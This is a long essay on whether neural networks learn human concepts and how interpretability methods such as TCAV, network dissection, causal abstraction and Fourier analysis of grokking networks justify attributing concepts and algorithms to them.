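The gradient ∇*s* lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation increases, so *S* is how fast the score rises when the activation moves slightly towards "striped". For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for three zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0). The sensitivities are then 2.0, 0.2 and −0.6. The original TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity, here two-thirds. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) uses a variant that accounts for the size of the sensitivities by averaging them, which gives about 0.53.

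A linear classifier can often separate two sets of random pictures too, especially in a layer with many neurons, so finding a direction is weak evidence that the network represents the concept. Users therefore repeat the calculation with random pictures in place of the concept's examples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the scores for stripes differ from the random scores by more than chance. If they don't, users reject the concept.

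Several concepts passed the test. Freiesleben reports that Been Kim and colleagues found a classifier that relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and another that associated aprons with women. The linear classifiers detected colours and shapes accurately in early layers, but detected more complex concepts such as gender better in later layers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* concludes that the vectors "do indeed correspond to their intended concepts".

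This conclusion is stronger than the t-test supports. In the earlier example, where only the basketballs are orange, a direction for *orange* would pass as a direction for *basketball*, because the random pictures also differ from the basketball pictures in colour. The user can replace the random pictures with examples of a rival concept, such as pumpkins, but has to think of the rival first. Freiesleben also points out that TCAV cannot find concepts that people lack, because nobody could supply the examples.

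### When the same pictures fit several concepts

Räz traces these difficulties to two older philosophical arguments. The worry that the best label on a fixed list may still be wrong comes from Bas van Fraassen's 1989 "bad lot" argument against inferring that the best available explanation is true.

People could inspect the active regions themselves instead of relying on the list, but this leads to the other argument, W. V. Quine's on the indeterminacy of reference. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", and pointing at rabbits cannot settle which, because the two are always present together. Räz treats the airplane and the shiny tube as another such case.

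Räz's example is easier to resolve than Quine's. Some shiny tubes are not airplanes, and some airplanes are matt, so new pictures could show whether a unit responds to airplanes or to shiny tubes. No picture could distinguish *airplane* from *undetached airplane parts*, but that ambiguity affects human words as much as network units, so it gives no special reason to doubt that a unit's concept matches ours.

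One of Räz's two proposed remedies, borrowed from population biology, is to look for the same concept with several imperfect methods and trust the result more if they agree. For example, a TCAV direction could be checked against feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates part of the network. Räz considers these two methods independent because only feature visualisation depends on a difficult optimisation. But they are not independent for the error he is worried about, because in both a person decides which concept the pictures show. Someone who mistakes a shiny tube for an airplane could make the same mistake twice.

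His other remedy, synthetic data, deals with the problem more directly. If researchers generate the pictures, they can label the intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, and vary each one separately. They could render matt airplanes and polished pipes. This answers the shiny-tube objection for every rival concept that someone has thought of. The bad-lot objection remains because researchers still have to decide what to vary, and Räz says the main challenge is to find a principled system for labelling intermediate concepts.

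He also doubts that one can fully understand a concept in isolation. Languages have different numbers of colour words, and when the number changes, the boundaries of all the categories move. The classes a network has to predict, and the space it has to represent them, may similarly affect where each of its concepts ends. A unit could then match the word "airplane" on typical cases but differ from it on borderline ones because the network has different neighbouring concepts.

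### A stricter test with invented shapes

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, published the year before Räz's article, Lovering and Pavlick turned some of the conditions that Fodor set for concepts in 1998 into four tests. They generated synthetic pictures of 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. They therefore knew exactly which simpler concepts made up each class. They tested five networks, three of them already trained on other pictures.

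1. The network has to name new pictures correctly, which shows that its labels depend on the right visible properties. The networks managed about 98%. When each class had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, the three networks with earlier training still got about 75% right on pictures where colour no longer gave the answer. Guessing would score 5.6%.

2. A probe for a property such as "vertical" has to work on classes it was not trained on. Accuracy was around 75% when the probe had seen each property in only one class, and higher when it had seen more.

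3. Deleting one property from the activations has to leave the others readable. This mostly worked.

4. Deleting a property also has to change what the network predicts. Without information about layout, it should no longer be able to distinguish two classes that differ only in layout.

All five networks failed the fourth test. Their accuracy on the deleted property stayed far above chance, and deleting more directions made them worse at everything, including the properties that should have been unaffected. The final prediction apparently depended on information the probes did not detect. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks may encode "dax" as a separate unit alongside *oval* and *horizontal*, and use only the "dax" unit to choose a name. They also warn that the deletion method may be at fault, since it removes only information that a linear classifier can read.

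The networks had passed three tests that many researchers would accept as evidence of a concept. Controlling the pictures removed most doubts about what a probe was detecting, but it could not show that the network used what the probe detected. Fodor's condition is that concepts cause what a thinker does, and only the fourth test addresses it.

The researchers also asked 150 people to sort the pictures into the same classes. The most common answer matched the correct label only 63% of the time, mainly because people found it hard to tell clean outlines from fuzzy ones. The researchers do not conclude that people lack the concept *fuzzy*, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. Perceptual errors are therefore weak evidence that a network or a person lacks a concept.

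### Evidence for human concepts, and against single units

Freiesleben's review treats whether networks learn human concepts and where they store them as separate questions. He finds evidence on both sides of the first. In transfer learning, engineers reuse part of a trained network for a new task and often get excellent results with little new data. This would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its original training images, so its features are general. They need not be human concepts, however, and Freiesleben relies on TCAV for evidence that networks learn those.

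The main evidence that networks also use non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause large errors. In a well-known case, adding noise too faint for people to notice made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In another, a small printed patch made classifiers label almost anything next to it as a toaster. Freiesleben argues that such attacks would fail if networks used all and only the concepts that people use. He cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that some of the features behind these errors reliably predict the correct class in ordinary pictures, although people don't use them. For example, a network might identify sweaters by a fine texture. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and he speculates that far more of the useful concepts are non-human than human.

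He is much more sceptical about single units. Even the best examples in *Network Dissection* reach an overlap score of only about 0.3, and he finds no explanation for the cut-off of 0.04. In ResNet, only a small fraction of units exceed that cut-off, and only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit at all. Other concepts match many units, up to 37 in the case of "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units had little effect on overall accuracy but reduced accuracy on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% for one class.

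From these figures he infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes. That doesn't follow, because if the units are redundant, removing a few could have almost no effect while removing all of them had a large one. His complaint about the overlap scores is stronger, but those scores measure whether a unit marks an object's outline, and a unit can be a good sign that a picture contains an airplane without marking the airplane's outline. Unit 150, which separated airplane pictures from others fairly well, may be such a unit.

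Freiesleben also discusses experiments by Leavitt and Morcos on selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds differently to different classes. They added a term to the training objective that either encouraged or discouraged selective units. Discouraging them could even improve accuracy, while encouraging them lowered it. So a network doesn't need selective units to classify well. This makes it less likely that networks generally represent concepts in single units, but it is little evidence about what a selective unit represents. It also isn't evidence against directions of the kind TCAV finds, which can involve many units.

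Chris Olah and colleagues, whom Freiesleben describes as perhaps the strongest proponents of concepts in single units, rely on a different kind of evidence. They trace how units combine, as in the work on curve detectors. In one network they found a car detector that draws on units for windows, car bodies and wheels. These connections support the label "car" better than overlap alone does, because a unit that detected only car-like colours or outlines would not need input from a wheel detector. They also encode part of what people know about cars, which is that they have wheels. However, the argument depends on the labels "wheel" and "window" being correct, and other labels might fit those units equally well or better.

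### Proxies that work until they fail

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) takes a position between these two, arguing that networks develop substitutes for concepts but do not have concepts themselves. Something in a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal role as a concept in all of those tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set.

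Boge sets a modest standard for real concepts, to avoid excluding networks by definition. His example is Alex, a parrot that could answer questions about whether two objects had the same colour or shape, including objects it had never seen. Explaining this requires assuming that Alex had connected representations of different colours and shapes, which it could combine. Boge adds that concepts must be open to revision. For example, a student who has barely heard of epigenetics can gradually connect it to other things she understands.

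Much of Boge's evidence about networks comes from a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues of a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. When they switched off the units associated with trees, the pictures contained fewer trees. This showed that the units played a causal role, which the overlap scores of *Network Dissection* alone could not have shown. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the pictures improved when the researchers switched those units off. Boge argues that no person who understood what a bed is would connect beds with smudges, and that the generator had learned only which patterns of pixels tend to occur together.

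The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. They show that some units correspond to nothing people would name, but to show that the units for beds are defective, he would need to show that those units depend on the smudges. His definition also makes it hard to distinguish a proxy from a concept that someone has only partly learned. Freiesleben's example is a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. She succeeds at some tasks and fails at others, but one would normally say that she has part of the concept of addition. Boge's best reply is that the child can extend what she knows, whereas a network trained for a single objective may not be able to.

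Cameron Buckner is more willing to credit networks with something like concepts. He holds that image classifiers form their own "conceptualizations" by a kind of abstraction from experience, and that this explains why they succeed in so many areas. He also thinks that critics judge their errors unfairly. In experiments by Zhou and Firestone (2019), people could often predict which wrong label a network would give to an adversarial picture, so some of these errors make sense to people. The network is also limited to a fixed set of labels, so it cannot label a picture as a panda with odd noise on it. Boge replies that such cases are a selected minority, and cites pictures that networks classify correctly until someone slightly shifts or rescales the pixel values. Such failures show that the network's classifications depend on something people ignore but, as with the sorting experiment, they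 don't establish that no concept is present.

By Jaegwon Kim's method, finding a proxy would reduce only the part of a concept's role that matters for the tasks in question.

The "Actually Smart Hans" problem in Boge's title concerns networks that do better than people. Boge worries about a network relying on a feature that is real and generally useful, but for which nobody has a concept. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended cues from its trainer. Networks have a similar weakness when they instead rely on features that work only in their training and test data.

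He illustrates it with SciNet, a network that learned to predict the motion of a pendulum by compressing its observations into three internal units. One unit tracked the pendulum's damping constant, another tracked its spring constant, and the third was barely active. The researchers had not given the network either concept, and they could recognise both only because they already knew which quantities to plot the units against. If the pendulum had depended on a quantity unknown to physics, the network might have predicted its motion just as well, but the same plots would have shown nothing the researchers could interpret. Matches with familiar concepts are much easier to find, so the matches that researchers report are not a fair sample of what networks learn.

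### Checking whether the concepts add up to the prediction

Newer methods find directions automatically instead of asking the user for a concept. They weight each direction by its importance to a class and leave people to recognise what the directions have in common. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested whether such explanations account for what the network computes. They did not test Network Dissection or TCAV, but the question applies to any explanation that presents a prediction as the result of a few concepts.

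Their test takes the explanation literally. If a picture scores highly for "car" because it contains wheels and headlights, then multiplying each concept's activation by its importance and adding the results should give the network's actual score for "car". In symbols, the reconstructed score for class *i* is

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ *c*ᵢₖ,

where *c*ᵢₖ is how strongly concept *k* is present and *α*ᵢₖ is its importance. They apply the test to a network's last layer, which really does compute its scores as weighted sums. After converting the scores to probabilities, they add up the differences between the explanation's probabilities and the network's and halve the total. An error of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 is the worst possible.

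They tested the measure on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation used the last layer's own weights as its directions and importances, and its error was 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the directions were random too. Two older measures failed this test. One could not distinguish the perfect explanation from the one with random importances, because it ignored importances. A version of the other scored the perfect explanation as picking the same class as the network in only 9% of cases, and the completely random one in almost 98%.

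Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on a network that classifies photographs of objects, with five concepts per class. Errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.932. The lowest came from a sparse autoencoder, a technique that researchers used on language models before image models. A method called ICE matched the network's top class for 98.9% of pictures but had an error of 0.628, so its concepts were a very misleading guide to the probabilities the network assigned to the classes. Allowing more concepts helped only some of the methods.

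The authors conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Some error is inevitable with only five concepts per class, and they don't say how small it would have to be, but errors this large are a serious problem for the claim that the listed concepts explain the prediction. The study also gives reason to be cautious about Freiesleben's demand that researchers remove a unit and see what happens. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and may produce activations unlike those from any real picture, to which the network reacts unpredictably. The same doubt applies to the failed fourth test in Lovering and Pavlick's experiment.

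A low error would not show that people had named the concepts correctly, because the calculation does not use the labels. The perfect explanation in the check consisted entirely of the network's own weights, and nobody had to recognise a wheel or a stripe in them.

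## A network that compares pairs, and the algorithm attributed to it

Nobody can say exactly what counts as an airplane or a stripe, so when a unit doesn't match its label, researchers can always blame the label. Some tasks leave less room for this excuse because a short algorithm gives the correct answer in every case. The psychologist David Premack introduced one such task in 1983. A subject sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds next to two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square next to a smiling face and a frowning one. It is "no" for two diamonds next to a smiling face and a frowning one.

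Psychologists use this task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees can solve it, though chimpanzees and two-year-old children need some help from explicit symbols. Experiments have not shown that pigeons or other primates can. Geiger and others showed in 2023 that neural networks can learn to solve the task for new objects, which some theorists had argued was impossible. This raised the question of whether a trained network solves it the way psychologists had proposed that people do.

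### Three checks for sameness

The psychologists' proposal has three steps: check whether the first two objects are the same, whether the other two are, and whether those two results are the same. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard write this as a circuit. Four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, encode the objects as 0 or 1. The variable *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂ and 0 if not, *B*₂ does the same for *A*₃ and *A*₄, and the answer *C* is 1 ("yes") if *B*₁ = *B*₂. The target concept is *same*, which the circuit applies three times.

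Correct answers alone do not show that a network works like this. With inputs of 0 and 1, the right answer is "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so a network could succeed by counting the 1s, or by comparing *A*₁ with *A*₃ and *A*₂ with *A*₄. Researchers have to examine the network's intermediate steps to tell these methods apart.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when one may attribute such steps to a network. It treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The network's variables are the activations of its neurons, and the algorithm's are high-level variables such as *B*₁. A test goes as follows:

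1. Give each high-level variable its own group of neurons.
2. Choose an alignment map, *τ*, that translates the activations of each group into a value of its variable.
3. Intervene on the network, make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and let both run.
4. Check that *τ* translates the network's final state into the algorithm's.

If *i* is an intervention on the network *L*, and *ω*(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm *H*, the condition is

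*τ*(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, *ω*(*i*)).

When this holds for every permitted intervention, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but makes no false predictions about the effects of those interventions.

Most tests use interchange interventions. The experimenter runs the model on a "source" input and records a variable's value, then runs the model on a "base" input while holding the variable at that value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which the base and the source are the same input.

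### Working a small network by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the theory with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, and every neuron replaces negative sums with zero. The neurons in the first hidden layer compute

*h*₁ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *h*₂ = *x*₂ − *x*₁, *h*₃ = *x*₃ − *x*₄, *h*₄ = *x*₄ − *x*₃.

Since at most one neuron of each pair is above zero, *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, *d*₁, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the size of the difference between the other two, *d*₂. The second hidden layer computes *d*₁ − *d*₂, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂. The output neuron gives these four values the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its sum is

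|*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂).

The answer is "no" if this sum is positive and "yes" if it isn't.

| Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (both pairs match) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 (neither matches) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 (only the first matches) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |

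With weights of −1 in place of −0.99, the sum could never be positive and every answer would be "yes".

The alignment assigns *h*₁ and *h*₂ to *B*₁, which is 1 if they are equal, and likewise *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer. A test of *B*₁ can use 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 0, 0 as the source. The right answer to both is "no". The first two objects in the source differ, so *B*₁ is 0. Setting *B*₁ to 0 in the base makes it equal to *B*₂, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". In the network, the source gives *h*₁ and *h*₂ the values 0 and 1. Copying them into the base changes its first hidden layer to 0, 1, 0, 1. The output sum is then −1.98, so the network answers "yes", as the algorithm predicted, although neither input produces that answer by itself.

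A wrong alignment fails this test. If the experimenter aligned *B*₁ with *h*₁ alone, the interchange would copy a 0 over a 0, and the answer would still be "no". Across all possible bases and sources, interchanging *h*₁ alone gives the predicted answer in 11 of 16 cases (69%), whereas the correct alignment gives it in 100%. Geiger and colleagues also built a larger network of the same kind for three different shapes, with 81 possible inputs, and provided code that confirms the match for interventions on *B*₁, on *B*₂ and on both at once.

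The small network also rules out the method that compares *A*₁ with *A*₃. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same activations in every hidden layer, but *A*₁ equals *A*₃ only in the first. No map from those layers, however complicated, could therefore recover the result of the comparison.

### Rotating the activations of a trained network

When Geiger and others trained a network on the task, they could not find groups of neurons that matched *B*₁ and *B*₂. They succeeded only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

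Training rewards correct outputs, whether or not each variable has its own neurons. Later neurons compute weighted sums, so they can read a value from a direction that runs across many neurons as easily as from a single neuron. Suppose a layer of two neurons encodes *B*₁ along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *B*₂ along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). When both variables are 1, the activation is the sum of these vectors, (−0.2, 1.4). When *B*₁ changes to 0, the activation becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons change, so an experimenter who copied in the value of only one would disturb both variables. After a rotation that lines up the axes with the two directions, the activation instead changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The experimenter can then replace one coordinate, rotate back and let the network continue.

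A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation. The experimenter decides how many of the rotated coordinates each variable gets, and an optimiser adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The search therefore fits the map to the description it is meant to test. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers, compared with one for the threshold that turned unit 150 into an airplane detector. This freedom is still modest, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles and cannot treat any input as a special case.

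### Whether the network represents sameness

The small network meets all three of Harding's conditions for representing that two faces have the same expression. The neurons *h*₃ and *h*₄ carry information about this property, because they are equal exactly when the expressions match. The network uses this information, because changing whether the neurons are equal reverses its answer. The neurons can also misrepresent the faces. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and an experimenter sets *h*₃ to 1, the output sum is 0.01 and the network wrongly answers "no".

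These results depend on the assumption that the inputs already stand for faces. If *x*₃ and *x*₄ encoded arrows, the same two neurons would represent sameness of direction. Whether a system has a general concept of *same* depends on what else it can compare. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who solves the task with shapes and faces and can also tell "up" from "down". If she failed when arrows replaced the faces, they would conclude that her internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain.

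A second circuit in the same paper shows how much Harding's conditions leave open. Its variable *D*₁ compares *A*₁ with *A*₂, *D*₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and *C* copies *D*₂. *D*₁ has no effect on the answer, and no part of the circuit compares *A*₃ with *A*₄ separately. But *B*₂ equals 1 exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂, so the states of this circuit map one-to-one to those of the original. Under that map, setting *B*₁ to 1 means holding *D*₁ at 1 and replacing the rule for *D*₂ with one that compares only *A*₃ and *A*₄, which adds the separate comparison that the circuit lacked. If complex interventions like this are allowed, the circuit counts as carrying out the three checks, and its variables meet all of Harding's conditions.

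### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. One could list the possible inputs one after another, as one can with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
3. In every layer, each possible output follows from at least one activation.
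4. The network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, provided that the map may recode each layer's activations in any one-to-one way and that interventions use only values that some input can produce. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as a mapping from any network to any algorithm, but the theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The narrower result is still a problem, because the dispute is about which steps the network takes to reach those answers.

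By the second assumption, each activation identifies the input that produced it, so anything the algorithm would compute from that input can be worked out from the activation. The map first recodes the activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. This is possible because one real number can distinguish any list of inputs, even an infinite one. The proof then assigns one coordinate to *B*₁ and another to *B*₂. The value of *B*₁ can be read off by finding the input from its coordinate and checking whether the first two objects in that input are the same.

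The other stage deals with interventions. Copying the coordinate for *B*₁ from a different input creates a code that no single input would produce, because its coordinates identify different inputs. The map must assign an activation to this code, and nothing has yet determined which. One can therefore calculate what the algorithm would output after the intervention and choose an activation that makes the rest of the network produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to the activation leave the output unchanged, so there are always enough activations to give each code a different one.

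Such a map is in effect a look-up table that contains the algorithm. The network contributes only the last step, from the chosen activation to the output. The hand-built network discards information, so the theorem does not apply to it. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost never discard information when their weights are random and rounding is ignored.

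### Perfect matches in untrained models

Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity, because proving that a map exists does not guarantee that anyone can find it. For the task with pairs, they encoded each object as four numbers and used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer, which was more than 99% accurate. The simplest maps assigned a group of individual neurons to each variable. Linear maps first rotated or reflected the activation space, and non-linear maps were neural networks that could also run backwards.

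Maps to single neurons generally did worst. With linear maps, the three-step algorithm fitted much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made the separate comparisons. With non-linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons took place. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their maps lacked the capacity to find it.

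The next experiment used language models and a task about names. After a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. The models came from the Pythia family, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The four sizes ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Non-linear maps could still match the algorithm to models of every size, and they did so with 100% accuracy when the models were untrained.

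These untrained models did not solve the task, so this result goes beyond the theorem. The most likely explanation is that the map learned to solve the task. An untrained model's activations still contain the whole sentence, so a map with eight layers can work out the order of the names. It can then select an activation that makes the model output the right name, which is what its training rewarded.

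### Rocks, walls and computation

Philosophers had already met a simpler form of this problem. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches the system's changes to the steps of the computation. In 1988 he argued that this definition makes the idea of carrying out a computation trivial. Suppose a machine passes through the states *a*, *b* and *a* again, and a rock is in three slightly different physical states, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, over three seconds. If *a* stands for "*r*₁ or *r*₃" and *b* for *r*₂, the rock has carried out the machine's computation. Similarly, John Searle suggested in 1992 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program's structure.

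David Chalmers answered that the mapping must do more than fit one sequence of events. The computation's state must have several components, each corresponding to a different part of the system, and the causal relations between the parts must also hold for states that never occurred. The mapping for the rock doesn't specify what would have happened if the rock had started in a fourth state.

Causal abstraction has similar requirements, and the theorem shows that a network can meet them and still match every algorithm for its task. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this an even stronger triviality argument. In terms of Kim's account of reduction, the algorithm defines a causal role for *B*₁, but if the map is unrestricted, too many things can fill that role.

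They also offer a more favourable reading. Many people hold that a causal explanation identifies what one could change to alter the outcome. The proof shows how to do this in terms that people understand, such as "make the first pair count as different", and guarantees that changing one variable leaves the others unaltered. They are therefore inclined to accept that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map of this kind exists, at least if the aim is to explain one precisely defined behaviour.

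The untrained language models are a strong reason to reject that reading. With the right map, an experimenter could control which name such a model produced, but the control came from the map, much as if someone had attached a second, trained network to the model. The experimenter would learn very little about the model itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard partly concede this, accepting that interventions too complex to find or carry out might not provide a good causal explanation.

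### What it costs to limit the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This is partly justified by how networks work, since a later neuron can use whatever a weighted sum can extract. It also fits the results for the largest Pythia model, which began to master the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage of training, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear assumption, but that they cannot formally justify it. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they too may learn some of the task.

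This remedy misses anything a network encodes non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the list as the vector's length. The same symbol in two places therefore lies along the same line, and no rotation can separate the places. Other apparent exceptions are less serious. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. No single direction can encode a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane containing it, and an experimenter can then interchange the whole plane. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly, although there were similar doubts about how a model trained on Othello moves encoded the board. Linearity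 is a reasonable working assumption, but researchers who use only linear maps have not tested it.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who use probes have tried subtracting a probe's score on random labels, measuring how accuracy rises with complexity, and calculating how much information it takes to describe the probe. None of these methods determines how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. The paper's title refers to this dilemma, in which linear maps may miss what is there, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled limit on complexity. Comparisons between models are still informative. The eight-layer map fitted the largest Pythia model before and after training, but maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only as training advanced. Training had evidently made the relevant information easier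 to extract, although nobody can say which map is right.

Requiring maps to generalise and predict is more promising, because it directly tests whether a map has merely memorised cases. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the language models had low accuracy on names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. Such a test has to use inputs of a new kind, because the maps for untrained models also scored highly on inputs set aside for testing, which resembled the inputs used to train the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a positive example from Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models. These variables helped to predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Canadian dollars in one version and in Turkish lira in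 another.

This demand also requires someone to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. The hand-built network matches the three-step algorithm perfectly when its inputs are 0 or 1. With other numbers, it gives the wrong answer whenever both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times as large as the other. If *d*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is 0.001, for example, the output sum is about 0.008 and the answer is "no", although neither pair matches. The network still compares pairs on the inputs for which it was designed, so it would be odd to conclude that it doesn't compare pairs at all. A failure to generalise may show only that a concept is narrower than its label. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that predicting how far a trained network's concept extends also requires knowing how the network learns, which no map of its finished state can show.

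The three equality checks are about as good a target as interpretability could have, because they are precise and psychologists proposed them before anyone looked for them inside a network. But researchers can still adjust the map, so specifying the target in advance does not by itself justify a bridge principle such as "these rotated coordinates are *B*₁". It would be better evidence if the same search, with the same kind of map, failed on an untrained network and on rival algorithms that give the same answers. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to passing the untrained-network part of this test, and the eight-layer map failed it completely.

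## Networks that learned modular addition and group multiplication

Researchers who studied how networks do arithmetic trained a small network, examined its weights and activations, and found mathematics they already knew, whereas those who studied the task with pairs had begun with a proposed algorithm. Because this mathematics is exact, the arithmetic researchers could try to derive the network's answers from their description of it, as Nagel's derivability condition requires.

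Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs as training data. The network first memorised the training pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose abruptly to almost 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

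### Addition as rotation

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds *a* and *b* modulo *P* in three steps.

1. It turns each number into an angle by placing the numbers around a circle. The angle for *a* is *wa*, where *w* is 360°/*P* multiplied by a whole number *k*, the frequency. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.

2. It combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry: cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.

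3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a number of full turns.

For example, in addition modulo 6, each step around the circle is 60°, so 4 and 5 lie at 240° and 300°. Their cosines are −0.5 and 0.5, and both sines are about −0.87. The first identity gives −0.25 − 0.75 = −1, and the second gives 0. These are the cosine and sine of 180°, the angle for 3. Among the possible answers, 3 scores highest (1), followed by 2 and 4 (0.5), 1 and 5 (−0.5), and 0 (−1).

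With 113 numbers on the circle and only one frequency, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer. The network therefore uses five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so different wrong answers score close to the right one. The network adds up the five scores, and only the right answer scores high at all five frequencies.

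### Evidence from weights, removals and training

The researchers recognised the trigonometry after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They analysed these patterns with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The transform is a fixed change of coordinates that needs no training, so their main choice was which waves to keep. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the weights that encode the inputs, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

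The weights that turn the last neurons' outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured the activations along the matching directions, the combined waves predicted by the second step accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. The formula in the third step, with only five fitted coefficients, explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores.

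They then removed parts of the scores and measured the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. If the network had done equally well without the five frequencies, that would have been strong evidence against the account.

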